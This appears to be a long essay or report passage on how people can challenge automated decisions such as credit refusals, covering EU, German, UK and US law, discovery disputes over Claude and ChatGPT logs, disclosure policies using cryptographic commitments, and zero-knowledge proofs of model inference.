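Companies often reply that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data. The Court of Justice ruled that a company with this objection must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the customer may see. Austrian law had generally excluded access when it would endanger a trade secret. The Court of Justice held that EU law does not allow this, because the authority or court has to weigh the interests in each case.

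The ruling would help the loan applicant most if her data were wrong. She would spot the mistake immediately if the lender told her that debts of $42,000 had counted heavily against her. The ruling would help much less if she suspected that the lender had switched models, because she could not test what the lender told her. The court's suggestion about changed data amounts to a counterfactual explanation and has the weakness that Freiesleben and colleagues found.

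The rule on secrets may matter more in such a dispute, because a court that receives the protected material could ask an expert to compare it with what the company told the customer. But the judgment doesn't require this comparison, and the company selects what to give the court as protected information.

### The SCHUFA judgments

On October 21, 2026, Germany's Federal Court of Justice applied these principles to SCHUFA, the country's best-known credit bureau, in four cases (I ZR 227/25 to I ZR 230/25). SCHUFA won all four appeals, but Rijo (2026), in *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court*, reads the court's written reasons as a rejection of the bureau's main argument.

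Pfitzer (2026), in *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score*, describes the letter that the claimant in the first case received from SCHUFA in October 2023. A table listed every score SCHUFA had sent to companies about him over the previous twelve months, with a rating for each type of data, such as past payment problems or the length of his credit history. The estimated chance that he would meet his obligations varied between 2.13% and 22.43% on requests from the same bank, and the letter contained no explanation for the variation.

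A court in Chemnitz dismissed his claim for an explanation. The appeal court in Dresden ordered SCHUFA to tell him how it weighted the criteria that most influenced his score, and how much could reliably be inferred from the score. It did not order SCHUFA to disclose the algorithm.

The Federal Court set that order aside because the Dresden court had not examined whether the scores had harmed him. He is entitled to an explanation only if another company relied heavily on a score when it decided whether to enter, carry out or end a contract with him. This probably excludes his "base score" of 20.22%, which SCHUFA says it calculates only to inform consumers and never sends to anyone else. The Dresden court must now hear all four cases again.

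It is hard for an outsider to show that a bank relied on a score. In June 2025 the Nuremberg appeal court had held that a score's possible influence on the bank was not enough (OLG Nürnberg, 2025). Five other German appeal courts had also set strict standards. The Federal Court rejected these standards, reasoning that a right under EU law must be usable in practice and that no single party here has all the information.

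Under the new rule, the claimant has to show that the bureau sent a score to a company and that the company made an unfavourable decision about a contract at around the same time. The court then presumes that the score was decisive. Suppose a bureau sends a loan applicant's score to a bank on March 3 and the bank refuses her on March 5. The bureau then has to cast doubt on the connection, for instance with evidence that the bank turned her down because she had no job. It can't simply point out that banking law requires banks to make their own assessment, because that duty doesn't show how much weight a bank gives the score in practice.

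The presumption concerns only the link between the score and the refusal. It is no reason to think the score was wrong, so a claimant who benefits from it gets only an explanation. It may also be of little use against a lender that runs its own model and has an employee approve the results, because the Federal Court justified it by the difficulty of a dispute among three parties. An applicant facing one lender would have to persuade a court to extend it.

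If the presumption holds, SCHUFA's 2023 letter was inadequate. In it, SCHUFA rated each type of data from "++" to "–", but the court wants the company to explain how it arrives at those ratings and how it weighs the types of data against one another. SCHUFA must also address obvious oddities, such as very different scores for the same person. Pfitzer reports that the judges rejected SCHUFA's general objection that such explanations would reveal a trade secret. A court or authority has to weigh even a real trade secret against the claimant's interest.

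Hubrig welcomes the presumption but objects that people get an explanation only after they have missed out on a loan or a flat. This is a fair objection for anyone who wants to check a score before making an important application, but it matters less to an applicant in a dispute, who has already received an unfavourable decision. She has more reason to worry about delay, since the four claimants asked about letters from 2023 and their cases were still undecided at the end of 2026.

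### Germany's new rule for scores

A new provision on scoring, section 37a of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act, took effect on November 20, 2026. Its text appears in the Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Recht und Verbraucherschutz* (2026), the committee report that recommended it in April. On request, whoever creates a score must tell the person:

- which of her data and which criteria went into it
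- how the most influential criteria, and categories of criteria, are weighted against one another
- how much this particular score can show (its *Aussagekraft*)
- which scores the company has created and who received them

The third item goes beyond the GDPR. The Federal Court held that the GDPR does not entitle anyone to information about how scientifically reliable a scoring model is.

A court could still find the second and third items too vague to enforce. The judges sent the SCHUFA claimants back partly because the Dresden order was too vague where it referred to the criteria that influence the score "most strongly" and to the score's "Aussagekraft". Section 37a uses the same two expressions, so an applicant who copies them into her claim may meet the same objection. She would do better to ask for something countable, such as the weights of the ten criteria that changed her score most.

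Section 37a also bars certain data from scores, including age, sex, name, address, social media data and payments in and out of bank accounts. SCHUFA's older scores used data including date of birth, gender and, in some circumstances, addresses, although Rijo notes that the parties disputed how much each type counted. If a list of criteria includes an applicant's postcode, for example, she may therefore have a direct legal argument without needing to know how the model used it.

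The company must keep the information needed for these answers for one year. An applicant refused in March who waits until the following April to ask may find that the information has been deleted. Because the duty covers only this information, a company could comply by storing a list of weights and discarding the model.

The provision applies directly only to decisions covered by Article 22 of the GDPR, according to the Datenschutzkonferenz's *Anwendungsbereich des neuen § 37a BDSG bei Scoring-Sachverhalten* (2026), a resolution by Germany's data protection authorities. Only EU law can set the general rules for when processing personal data is lawful, and a national law can only add an exception to the ban on automated decisions. The authorities still want companies to consider the list of barred data when a person makes the final decision.

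### Explanations when a person decides

Britain has kept the distinction between automated and human decisions. Under Articles 22A to 22D of its version of the GDPR, in force since February 2026, a decision counts as automated if it had no "meaningful human involvement". The government can issue regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement. The articles allow most automated decisions and restrict mainly those that use sensitive data, such as data about health or religion. The organisation must inform the person about the decision and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the decision. British courts may take the Dun & Bradstreet ruling into account but don't have to follow it.

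Other laws apply regardless of how much a person contributed to the decision. The EU's new Consumer Credit Directive, which Germany implemented in the same act as section 37a, applies whenever a credit check "involves" automated processing of personal data. Article 18 lets the consumer ask the lender for a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic of the automated part and its effect on the decision. She can then give her own view and request a review. For a refused borrower in the EU, this is probably a better starting point than Article 22, because the lender can't avoid these duties by saying that an employee made the final decision.

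Article 86 of the EU AI Act has a similar scope in other fields, such as hiring and education. If a decision significantly affects someone and they believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, they have a right to an explanation of the decision's main elements and of the role a high-risk AI system played in it. The request goes to the organisation that used the system, which may know far less about the model than the company that built it. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it. The Act's general start date was August 2, 2026, but the duties for high-risk systems of this kind begin only on December 2, 2027, so Article 86 probably has little practical effect until then.

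US credit law has for decades required lenders to give reasons for refusing credit, whether a person or a computer decides. Under Regulation B, the lender must normally notify an applicant within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses her, it must either state the specific main reasons or tell her that she can request them. It may not say only that she failed to reach the required score, but the official commentary does not require it to explain how or why a factor counted against her. For example, it can give "length of residence" as a reason without saying whether she had lived at her address for too short a time.

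If the refusal drew on a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires the lender to name the bureau and give her the score it used, along with the key factors behind that score, usually no more than four. She can get a free copy of the report if she asks within 60 days, and dispute any error in it. The bureau then generally has 30 days to investigate. An applicant whose file contains another woman's default could correct the error this way without learning anything about the model. These rights cover the bureau's report but not a figure that the lender's own clerk mistyped.

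Under Colorado's Senate Bill 24-205, as first passed in 2024, a company that made an unfavourable decision about matters such as credit, jobs or housing would have to state its main reasons, how far the AI system contributed, and the kinds and sources of the data used. The company could withhold trade secrets. The person affected could correct wrong data and appeal, with human review where technically feasible. Colorado later postponed the act, and rulemaking on automated decisions in 2026 may change what companies have to provide.

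### When withheld evidence counts against the company

The penalty for not explaining a decision usually doesn't change the decision. Under the GDPR, an authority can fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for violating people's rights of access. The person affected can also claim damages. LG Bayreuth (2025), a regional court judgment, held that these can cover the feeling of powerlessness that opaque processing causes. But neither a fine nor damages makes a loan refusal wrong, and a lender could pay the fine and leave its decision in place.

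The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes withholding evidence much riskier. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026. Suppose an insulin pump uses AI to set doses and a patient collapses. A claim would go through these stages:

1. The patient presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible, for example hospital records and the doses shown on the pump's display.
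2. Under Article 9, the court orders the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence that it holds. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court has to consider trade secrets.
3. If the manufacturer does not comply, the court presumes under Article 10 that the pump was defective.
4. The patient still has to prove the injury and its cause. Once the defect is established, the court presumes that it caused the injury if the injury is of a kind that such a defect typically produces.
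5. The manufacturer can rebut either presumption with evidence of its own.

The directive also helps patients who get the evidence but can't make sense of it. If technical or scientific complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the patient need only show that a defect or its causal role is likely, and the court will then presume it. A manufacturer therefore can't protect itself by handing over a million unexplained numbers. The court can also require the manufacturer to present its evidence in an accessible and understandable way.

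None of this would help the loan applicant. The directive covers death and injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss of data, with exceptions for property and data used for professional purposes. A wrongful refusal usually causes purely financial loss, discrimination or a breach of privacy, and the directive does not compensate people for these harms alone.

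In 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, which might have filled part of this gap. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems in fault-based claims, and presume that a defendant who refused had breached its duty of care. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025.

The applicant would then depend on the general rules for lawsuits. In US federal courts, Rule 37 lets a judge treat disputed facts as established against a party that disobeys an order to disclose evidence. The rule sets stricter conditions when electronic records have been lost. If a party did not take reasonable steps to keep records that it should have kept for a lawsuit it expected or was already fighting, and the records cannot be replaced, the judge may remedy the harm to the other side. The judge may presume that the records were unfavourable,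 or decide the case against the party that lost them, only if that party meant to deprive its opponent of them.

If the lender deletes the March record in April as part of a routine clean-up, before anyone has complained, the applicant probably gets no presumption, but she has a much stronger argument if it deletes the record in October, after her lawyer has written. Breaking the 25-month retention rule for credit applications does not automatically entitle her to the presumption. According to the official notes on Rule 37, a separate legal duty to keep a record is not necessarily a duty to keep it for the lawsuit.

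Section 444 of Germany's Code of Civil Procedure is similar. If a party destroys a document to stop its opponent from using it, the court may accept the opponent's account of what the document contained. Again the applicant has to show intent, which would be easier if the lender had published a commitment to the record and then failed to open it.

### Comparing the rules

| Rule | Who can ask | What they can get | If the company refuses |
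|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15(1)(h) and 22 | A person seriously affected by a solely automated decision | Which data the company used, and how | Complaint, court order, fine, damages |
| Germany, section 37a | A person scored for such a decision | Data, criteria, main weights, the score's explanatory power, recipients | As under the GDPR, and consumer associations can sue |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | A person seriously affected by a decision without meaningful human involvement | Information about the decision, human intervention | Complaint, court order, fine, damages |
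| EU Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18 | A consumer whose credit check involved automated processing | Explanation and review | Penalties set by each country |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | A person seriously affected by a decision based on a high-risk system | The system's role and the decision's main elements | Complaint to a supervisory authority |
| US credit notices | A refused credit applicant | Main reasons, and the credit report if the lender used one | Damages, action by regulators |
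| Colorado's 2024 act as first passed | A person facing an unfavourable decision on credit, work, housing and similar matters | Reasons, the system's contribution, correction and appeal | Action by the attorney general only |
| EU Product Liability Directive, Articles 9 and 10 | An injured person with a plausible claim | Relevant evidence that the manufacturer holds | The court presumes a defect |

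Only the last of these rules is about evidence in the strict sense. The others mainly require the company to make a statement about its decision, although some also require the underlying data. This fits Stewart's complaint that the law has focused on missing reasons.

No rule in the table requires a company to commit to a decision record in advance or to re-run its model for a challenger. The AI Act comes closest. Besides imposing logging duties, it lets public bodies that protect fundamental rights demand the documentation of a high-risk system (Article 77). If the documents are not enough to tell whether the system violated those rights, the body can ask for technical tests. An equality body could use this power to find out whether a lender's model treats women differently. A loan applicant can complain to that body but cannot order the test herself.

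According to the directive's preamble, a product liability court can order a defendant to create documents by compiling or sorting evidence it already has. A manufacturer might therefore have to extract one patient's doses from a huge log. The directive leaves open whether a court could also order the manufacturer to run the model again, since that would produce new evidence.

A borrower in the EU whose file overstates her debts can obtain the figure under Article 15 of the GDPR, have it corrected under Article 16, and request a review of the decision under the Consumer Credit Directive. A lender that relies on its model will probably review the decision by running the model again with the corrected figure. But it does not have to use the version of the model it used in March, so she might get the loan without learning whether the error caused the refusal.

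## Who may see the evidence, and on what conditions?

To challenge the lender's refusal, the applicant needs to see her own file, and her expert needs to run the lender's model. Neither needs a copy of the model or the names of other applicants. A disclosure policy sets these limits in advance. Each of its rules specifies who may see which item of evidence, what they may use it for, what form they see it in (such as a copy, a summary or a supervised inspection), and how long they may keep it.

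People need different evidence because they ask different questions. *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* (Ozturk and Aydiner, 2026) gives some examples. An auditor wants to reconstruct what a system did without special access from its vendor. An individual wants to check for herself what an answer is based on, and to get the same result if she checks again.

### A policy for the loan dispute

The table shows one possible policy.

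| Recipient | Her inputs | Her score | Model weights | Execution trace | Other applicants' records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant | All, with openings | Yes, and the cut-off | No | No | No |
| Her expert | All | Yes, and scores from test runs | Can run the model on the lender's machines but not copy it | Only if a re-run disagrees | A random sample without names, on the lender's machines |
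| Regulator | All | Yes | On request | On request | All, with names if needed |
| Court | Those in dispute | Yes | Only if the experts disagree about them | The disputed step | Summaries, or single records under seal |
| Public | No | No | A commitment | No | A commitment, the number of decisions and the error rate |

The applicant sees every input because she is the most likely to notice that a default on her record belongs to somebody else. She also sees the cut-off, so she can tell whether her case was close. The lender might object that future applicants could use the cut-off to game the model. A compromise would be to tell her only how far she was from the cut-off.

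The complainant's expert gets other people's records only because a claim of discrimination requires comparing her case with theirs. If she complains only about a wrong debt figure, the policy should withhold those records from the expert as well.

The parties also differ in how they may use the evidence and how long they may keep it. The applicant may keep her own data and use it as she likes. The expert may use the evidence only in this dispute and must delete working copies when it ends. The regulator may use the same records to investigate the lender's other refusals. The published commitments remain public permanently.

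### Opening one field at a time

Suppose the court needs the debt figure but has no reason to see the applicant's income. If the lender committed to her record as a single block, it would have to open all of it. It can avoid this by committing to each field separately:

c = H(field name ‖ value ‖ r),

where r is a random number as before, often called a salt, which the lender now draws afresh for every field. The lender combines these commitments in a small Merkle tree, and the root of that tree becomes the applicant's entry in the tree over all 100,000 records. To open the debt field, it reveals "debts", "$42,000", the salt and the neighbouring hashes. With eight fields in the record, that means 3 hashes inside the record and 17 above it, or 640 bytes in all.

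A single field is even easier to guess than a whole record. If a debt is a whole number of dollars below a million, anyone with an unsalted hash of it could find the figure by hashing every possible value, which takes a laptop about a second. A whole-number score between 0 and 1,000 would take at most 1,001 guesses. If the hash includes a 32-byte salt that the guesser doesn't know, this search becomes infeasible.

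Each field needs its own salt. If all eight fields shared one salt, opening the debt field would reveal that salt, and the recipient could then guess the income.

The neighbouring hashes tie the opened field to the record the lender signed in March. Without them, the lender could send a debt figure from a file it corrected in September, or combine the applicant's debts with someone else's score. Including the field name in the hash stops the lender from presenting an income of $42,000 as a debt.

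A genuine field can still mislead if the lender hides a related one. For example, the lender might open "missed payments: 2" but withhold a note that the bank later cancelled both as its own mistake. The recipient should therefore always get the full list of field names, even when most values stay hidden, and be able to ask the adjudicator to have another field opened.

Racioppi's log for AI agents contains commitments in place of sensitive values. Racioppi wants an outside service to issue extracts from the log as sealed evidence packages for audits and court cases, but this is still under discussion with possible partners.

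### How courts limit access

Cryptography can hide part of a record, but someone still has to decide which part to hide and control how people use what they have seen. Courts have several ways of doing this.

A judge can examine disputed material alone, which American lawyers call *in camera* review. EU law uses a similar step when a company claims that an explanation would reveal its secrets, as in the Dun & Bradstreet case. Very few people see the material this way, but a judge reading a model's documentation alone may not notice what is wrong with it, and the applicant can't respond to something she has not seen.

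A court can also restrict material to the other side's lawyers and experts. This works for model weights, which would mean nothing to the applicant, but it works badly for her own file. Her lawyer could see a record that she had defaulted on a loan but could not ask her whether it was true.

Companies tend to use this label too freely. In a copyright case against Anthropic, the company marked 9,418 exchanges between users and its model Claude as "attorneys' eyes only", along with usage statistics and two training datasets. The Northern District of California's *Order on Joint Discovery Submissions* (2025) found this blanket label inappropriate. It kept the label for the datasets and the most detailed statistics but lowered the exchanges and the remaining statistics to "Confidential".

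When material is large or very sensitive, the other side can inspect it under controlled conditions instead of receiving a copy. The *Bartz v Anthropic Case Management Statement* (2026) mentions a negotiated, court-approved protocol for inspecting training data and source code. Such inspection is risky because the company controls the equipment. The newspapers suing OpenAI, for example, lost their search results on one of its virtual machines. A company that can watch the searches may also learn what its opponent is looking for.

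Sealing keeps a document out of the public court file. The *Order on Sealing Motions in Bartz et al v. Anthropic PBC* (2026) starts from a strong presumption that the public may see court records, which the party asking for secrecy has to overcome. Vague claims of harm are not enough, nor is the fact that a protective order already covers the document. A lender could therefore give an internal bias test to an applicant's expert in confidence, and the test could still become public if the applicant's lawyer attached it to a filing.

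If an expert pastes the lender's documents into a chatbot, the company that runs the chatbot may keep them or train on them. Bush (2026), in *4 Emerging Approaches To AI Protective Order Language*, counts at least five federal district courts that issued or analysed restrictions on using AI tools with such documents between 2025 and early 2026.

### Private rules for AI disputes

Many contracts send disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court. JAMS (2024), one of the largest US arbitration providers, has rules for disputes about AI. According to Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *JAMS Publishes Artificial Intelligence Arbitration Rules But Are They Fit for Purpose* (2024), JAMS was the first arbitration provider to publish such rules.

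Under the JAMS rules, only experts may inspect an AI system. They do so in a secured environment that the system's owner sets up, and may not take anything out of it. The arbitrator appoints an expert only if both sides ask, and they normally split the cost. An earlier version of the rules, also from 2024, required the two sides to agree on every expert who gave an opinion on an AI system, and let the arbitrator choose if they couldn't. The current version suits a challenger who can afford her own expert, but a challenger who can't may need the lender's consent to get a neutral expert.

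A protective order applies automatically unless the parties agree on another. The text that JAMS attached to the earlier rules works like this:

- **Purpose.** Recipients may use the evidence only in the case itself.
- **Recipients.** "Confidential" material may go to the parties, their lawyers, the arbitrator, and experts and witnesses who have signed an undertaking. "Highly Confidential" material may go to the same people except the parties.
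- **Challenges to a label.** The two sides have seven days to settle an objection. If they fail, the objecting side drafts a letter to the arbitrator, and the other side has seven days to add its reply. If it misses that deadline, the label falls away.
- **Retention.** Recipients must return or destroy the material within seven days of the end of the case, and certify that they have done so. Lawyers may keep archive copies of filings and expert reports.

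The rule on missed deadlines is good because it stops a company from keeping a poorly justified confidentiality label by ignoring the objection. But the definition of "Highly Confidential" is very wide, covering any non-public document containing confidential financial or commercial information that the other side did not already have. A lender could try to apply that label to the credit bureau's entry about the other woman's default, and the applicant would then never see the mistake.

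The rules on electronic documents could also hurt her. Unless she shows a "compelling need", the lender doesn't have to search its backups or hand over most metadata, such as when someone created or changed a file. She would want this information if she suspected the lender wrote her record after she complained. She could do without it if the lender had published a commitment in March.

The people who praise these rules mostly have an interest in them. In an article published by JAMS, one of the drafters says the rules can save time, reduce costs and promote fair outcomes, but cites no case in which they did. *The Case for Keeping AI Disputes Out of Court* (2026), by the law firm Goodwin, says arbitration takes months, compared with nearly three years for the average federal civil case. The rules do set a fast timetable, with a hearing within 135 days of the preliminary conference, although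 the arbitrator can extend it. Goodwin's article is labelled as possible advertising and is addressed to AI companies that want to avoid disclosure.

### Five million exchanges with Claude

Disputes about discrimination or general practice need other people's records as well as the challenger's own. Two American copyright cases show how courts have handled this for AI logs.

In *Concord Music Group v. Anthropic*, music publishers say that Claude reproduces their song lyrics. They asked for users' prompts and Claude's replies, and the judge decided that a statistically significant sample would be enough. The publishers wanted a sample of 24.5 million records and Anthropic offered one million, according to the *Joint Discovery Submission Regarding Dispute as to Sampling Protocol* (2025).

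Both used the same kind of calculation. If a share p of all records is relevant, the sample needed to estimate that share is

n = z²(1 − p) / (e²p),

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence and e is the margin of error as a fraction of p. Both sides worked with p = 0.006%. Anthropic accepted a margin of 25%, which gives about one million records. The publishers wanted 5%, which gives about 25 million.

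The publishers argued that a small sample would miss rare but important events, such as searches for their lyrics by one of Anthropic's founders. Anthropic replied that the publishers had accused it of infringement on a massive scale but were now treating requests for lyrics as extremely rare.

At the hearing, the publishers' expert accepted margins of error from 5% to 25%, and Anthropic's accepted 10% to 50%. The judge chose about 11.3%, which requires a sample of five million records. That sample should contain 300 relevant exchanges, give or take 34, compared with 60, give or take 15, in the sample Anthropic proposed. The judge also held it against Anthropic's expert that the expert's declaration cited an article under a title and authors that Claude had made up while formatting the reference.

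Anthropic had to draw half of the records at random from the weeks before the lawsuit and half from the five months after it. The order gave the publishers no way to verify the draw, such as the public random number that NoCherry uses.

The judge let Anthropic mark all the exchanges "Confidential" to protect users, because reviewing and redacting each one would be impractical. In August 2025 the publishers asked for the names of people who had used Claude to get lyrics. *Music Publishers Denied Anthropic User Info In AI Case* (Eslinger, 2025) reports that the judge refused because she was not persuaded that the case required the names.

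The publishers later had to disclose evidence too. They had tested Claude and handed over the 4,659 exchanges they relied on, but not the failed attempts. In May 2025 the judge refused to make them produce the rest, which counted as their lawyers' protected work. By December they had put the investigation at issue, and she ordered them to produce every prompt their investigators and client witnesses had submitted since the lawsuit began, including the failures (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *Split decision magistrate judge allows deposition of Anthropic CEO Amodei*, 2025). An applicant who runs 50 test queries and shows a court the one that reversed her refusal may likewise have to disclose the other 49.

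### Twenty million conversations with ChatGPT

The New York Times and other newspapers sued OpenAI over similar claims about their articles. According to OpenAI's court brief in the dispute over user logs (OpenAI, 2025), the newspapers first proposed a sample of more than 1.4 billion conversations, later asked for 120 million, and finally accepted the company's offer of 20 million. They chose the conversations themselves from a list of metadata, which showed details such as dates but not what anyone had written.

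OpenAI then spent more than two months removing names, contact details and identifying numbers. When the newspapers asked for the whole sample, OpenAI refused. It proposed to search the 20 million conversations for the newspapers' content and hand over only the matches. The newspapers estimated that 0.001% to 0.006% of the total was relevant, which would be 200 to 1,200 of the 20 million conversations.

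The company's strongest objection was that removing names does not make a conversation private. Someone who describes their debts, immigration status or trading strategy has revealed private information even if the reader can't tell who they are. The users also had no part in the case and no chance to object.

Magistrate Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the entire sample in November 2025, in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*. In her view, OpenAI had not explained why removing identifying details, together with the existing protective order, was not enough to protect users. When she refused to reconsider in December, she added that conversations without any newspaper content were also relevant because they bore on OpenAI's defences.

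Wang also relied on the Concord order. OpenAI objected that Anthropic had volunteered its whole sample in that case, so the court had never weighed users' privacy against a demand for the whole sample. The distinction is fair, although the Concord judge did recognise users' privacy when she decided how to label the exchanges.

On January 5, 2026, District Judge Stein upheld Wang's orders. MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026) quotes his finding that she had "adequately balanced" privacy against relevance. He also rejected the complaint about the proposed search, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. In March, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs that predate its filter against reproducing protected text, as Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's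 Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports.

| | Concord v. Anthropic | New York Times v. OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the records | Anthropic, at random from two periods set by the judge | The newspapers, from metadata that OpenAI supplied |
| Size | 5 million prompts with replies | 20 million whole conversations |
| Protection for users | "Confidential" label, no user names | Identifying details removed, protective order |
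| Ruling | Produce the whole sample | Produce the whole sample |

These rulings could help the loan applicant if she claims discrimination, because they suggest that a court may let her expert see a whole sample instead of only the files the lender considers relevant. The expert would need ordinary approvals for comparison, just as the newspapers and OpenAI needed ordinary conversations.

But loan files are harder to make anonymous than most chats. A postcode, an employer, an income and the date of an application could easily identify one person, and the expert can't remove them without losing much of the information needed for the comparison. For these records, it would be better for the expert to work on the lender's machines and take away only summary figures than to receive a copy. The applicant also lacks the resources of the newspapers, which first asked for logs in May 2024 and needed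 20 months to get a final ruling on the sample.

### How small disclosures add up

A single opening may reveal very little, but a lender that faces thousands of challenges has to consider what they reveal together.

Suppose a scoring model multiplies each of 20 inputs by a weight and adds the results to a constant. Someone who can choose the inputs and see exact scores can work out the whole formula with 21 queries, one as a baseline and one more for each input. Stewart's proposed allowance of 50 queries would therefore let a single applicant copy this model, even though 50 queries cover only a tiny share of the possible inputs. A complicated model would take far more queries, but 4,000 applicants who each used 50 queries and pooled the answers would have 200,000.

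The form of an answer affects how much it reveals. "Approve" or "refuse" gives at most one bit of information, while a score from 0 to 1,000 can give almost ten. But a lender that returned only approvals and refusals would also hide useful evidence. In Stewart's example, Maria's score rose sharply when she changed her name but stayed just below the cut-off, so a yes-or-no answer would have shown no effect.

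Checks of the execution trace can leak the model too. If each challenge reveals a random 0.1% of the weights, then after k challenges, challengers will together have seen about 1 − 0.999^k of them, which is 63% after 1,000 challenges and 98% after 4,000. Proofs that reveal no data could avoid this.

Summary figures can expose other applicants. If an expert learns that 200 refused applicants had an average income of $41,000, and later that the average is $40,950 without one of them, subtraction gives that person's income:

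200 × $41,000 − 199 × $40,950 = $50,950.

Each average looks harmless by itself, so whoever approves the second request has to know about the first.

Evidence given to one party can later go to others. In December 2025, Wang directed OpenAI to give the newspapers' sample to the authors suing it as well. A rule that evidence may be used in only one case limits this sharing, but an expert will still remember how a model works after the case ends. A policy might also bar the expert from working for a competing lender for a year or two.

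The lender needs a running total for each model as well as a limit for each person. Racioppi's agents work under signed permissions that state a purpose, an expiry date and a quota. The system refuses anything a permission does not cover and logs every decision. A lender could issue similar permissions to see evidence.

If applicants share a limit on tests, those who complain early could use it up, so the policy should guarantee every applicant some tests. Once the total gets too high, one independent expert could run the remaining tests and report whether they support each challenge, without revealing the exact scores.

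### Who writes the policy

If nobody else writes the disclosure policy, the lender will, probably in the small print of the loan application. Goodwin advises companies to add an arbitration clause before anything goes wrong, since the clause decides where a later dispute will take place. The applicant would accept these terms months before she had any reason to care about disclosure.

Such a clause can also keep applicants from learning about one another. In *Pioneering Dispute Resolution*, O'Neal and Artigliere point out that the JAMS AI rules require all parties and their lawyers to keep the proceedings and the award confidential, whereas JAMS's ordinary rules bind only JAMS and the arbitrator. They see this as an advantage. But if the lender confused 300 applicants with other people, each might have to discover the problem separately. Confidential awards also don't provide the published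 precedents that Stewart wants.

A lender can also block challenges without an arbitration clause. It could mark every document highly confidential, take months to approve an expert, provide a machine too slow to run the model, or allow three test queries when twenty are needed. Each restriction might sound reasonable, and the applicant would struggle to show that together they made a challenge impossible.

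There is still a case for letting the lender draft the disclosure policy, because it knows best what a leak would expose. A regulator could then set the minimum that every applicant must get, approve the rest, and require the lender to publish a commitment to the policy before it makes any decisions. If the lender later wanted to withhold more, it would have to give an adjudicator specific reasons, and the adjudicator might assume the missing evidence was unfavourable.

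The regulator could also test the policy before approving it. It could submit an invented application, have the lender introduce an error into the file, and ask an expert working under the policy's restrictions to find the error. If the expert fails, the regulator should identify which restriction was responsible and loosen it.

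## Can a decision be proved correct without showing the model or the data?

The policies described so far require someone outside the lender to see or run the model. A zero-knowledge proof would let the applicant check her March refusal without giving anyone that access. Luck and colleagues give the example of an insurer that decides claims with a secret model. The insurer commits to the model, an auditor approves it, and each customer then gets a decision and a proof that the approved model produced it from that customer's data.

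### What the lender would prove

Suppose the lender's cut-off is 600 and the applicant scored 571. The lender would prove that it knows a model M, a set of inputs x, and two random numbers r and s that meet these conditions:

- H(M ‖ r) is the commitment to the model that the lender published in January.
- H(x ‖ s) is the commitment to the applicant's inputs that it published in March.
- M gives x a score of 571.

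| Visible to whoever checks the proof | Hidden |
|---|---|
| The commitment to the model | The model's weights |
| The commitment to her inputs | Her income, debts and other inputs |
| The score and the cut-off | The random numbers in both commitments |
| Often the number and size of the model's layers | Every value computed along the way |

The statement being proved must include the commitments to both her inputs and the model. Without the commitment to her inputs, the lender could search for any inputs that score 571 and prove something true but useless about those. The lender could also build a model that gives everybody 571 if the statement left out the commitment to the model.

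The applicant can see her own inputs, but the proof hides them, so she can share it with a newspaper or a consumer group without revealing her income.

A proof system must be complete, meaning an honest lender can always produce a proof that passes. It must also be sound, meaning a lender without such a model and inputs has almost no chance of producing one.

### How a model becomes a set of equations

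Most proof systems work only with whole numbers, which they add and multiply. The lender therefore has to rewrite its model in that form.

Decimals become fixed-point numbers. With four decimal places, a weight of 0.25 becomes 2,500 and an input of 1.5 becomes 15,000. Their product is 37,500,000, which has eight decimal places, so the lender divides by 10,000 to get 3,750, or 0.375. It proves the division with the equation

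37,500,000 = 3,750 × 10,000 + remainder,

and shows that the remainder lies between 0 and 9,999. Each such equation is called a constraint.

Some steps in a neural network are neither additions nor multiplications. A common one replaces negative numbers with zero. For these steps, the lender uses a lookup, which is a proof that each input-output pair in its calculation, such as (−2, 0) or (3, 3), appears in a public table of correct pairs.

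The numbers also wrap round at a fixed prime p, like hours on a clock. If p were 101, 60 + 60 would equal 19, and a cheat could present 19 as the correct sum. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) uses a prime close to 2^31. A sum of 32,768 products of 8-bit numbers can reach 2^29, so Solberg limits every value so that no equation wraps.

The lender now has a long list of values that satisfy all the equations. Showing the list would reveal the model, so the lender encodes the list as a polynomial, commits to the polynomial, and answers questions about its value at random points. Two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points. If d is about a million (2^20) and there are 2^124 points to choose from, a false polynomial matches the right one at a random point with probability at most 2^−104.

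A single wrong activation therefore affects almost every point that the checker could pick. By contrast, the path test of Anchuri and colleagues misses an altered neuron unless the path crosses it. Secret retries don't help the lender much, because each attempt has only about a 2^−103 chance of passing off a false result, according to Solberg.

This takes a lot of computation because the lender has to commit to nearly every value the model computes. For a text of 16,384 tokens and a model with 32 billion weights, Solberg counts about 600 billion committed values and 700 billion lookups.

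Matrix multiplication makes up most of a model's ordinary work, and proving it takes fairly little computation. A checker can test whether A × B = C by multiplying both sides by a random list of numbers instead of repeating the whole multiplication, and proof systems use a similar shortcut. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a system for proving how a model was trained, took only 4 to 6 seconds for the main matrix steps of models with a little over a billion weights. Softmax, which turns attention scores into shares that add up to one, took 56% to 64% of the total proving time. It works on a grid that compares every token with every other, so doubling the text quadruples the work.

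### Costs from 2024 to 2026

In 2024, zkLLM proved each inference correct in under 15 minutes for models with up to 13 billion weights. A year later, Qu, Sun and colleagues presented a faster method for small language models in *zkGPT*. According to Solberg, it proves a GPT-2 inference correct in about 22 seconds on an ordinary processor.

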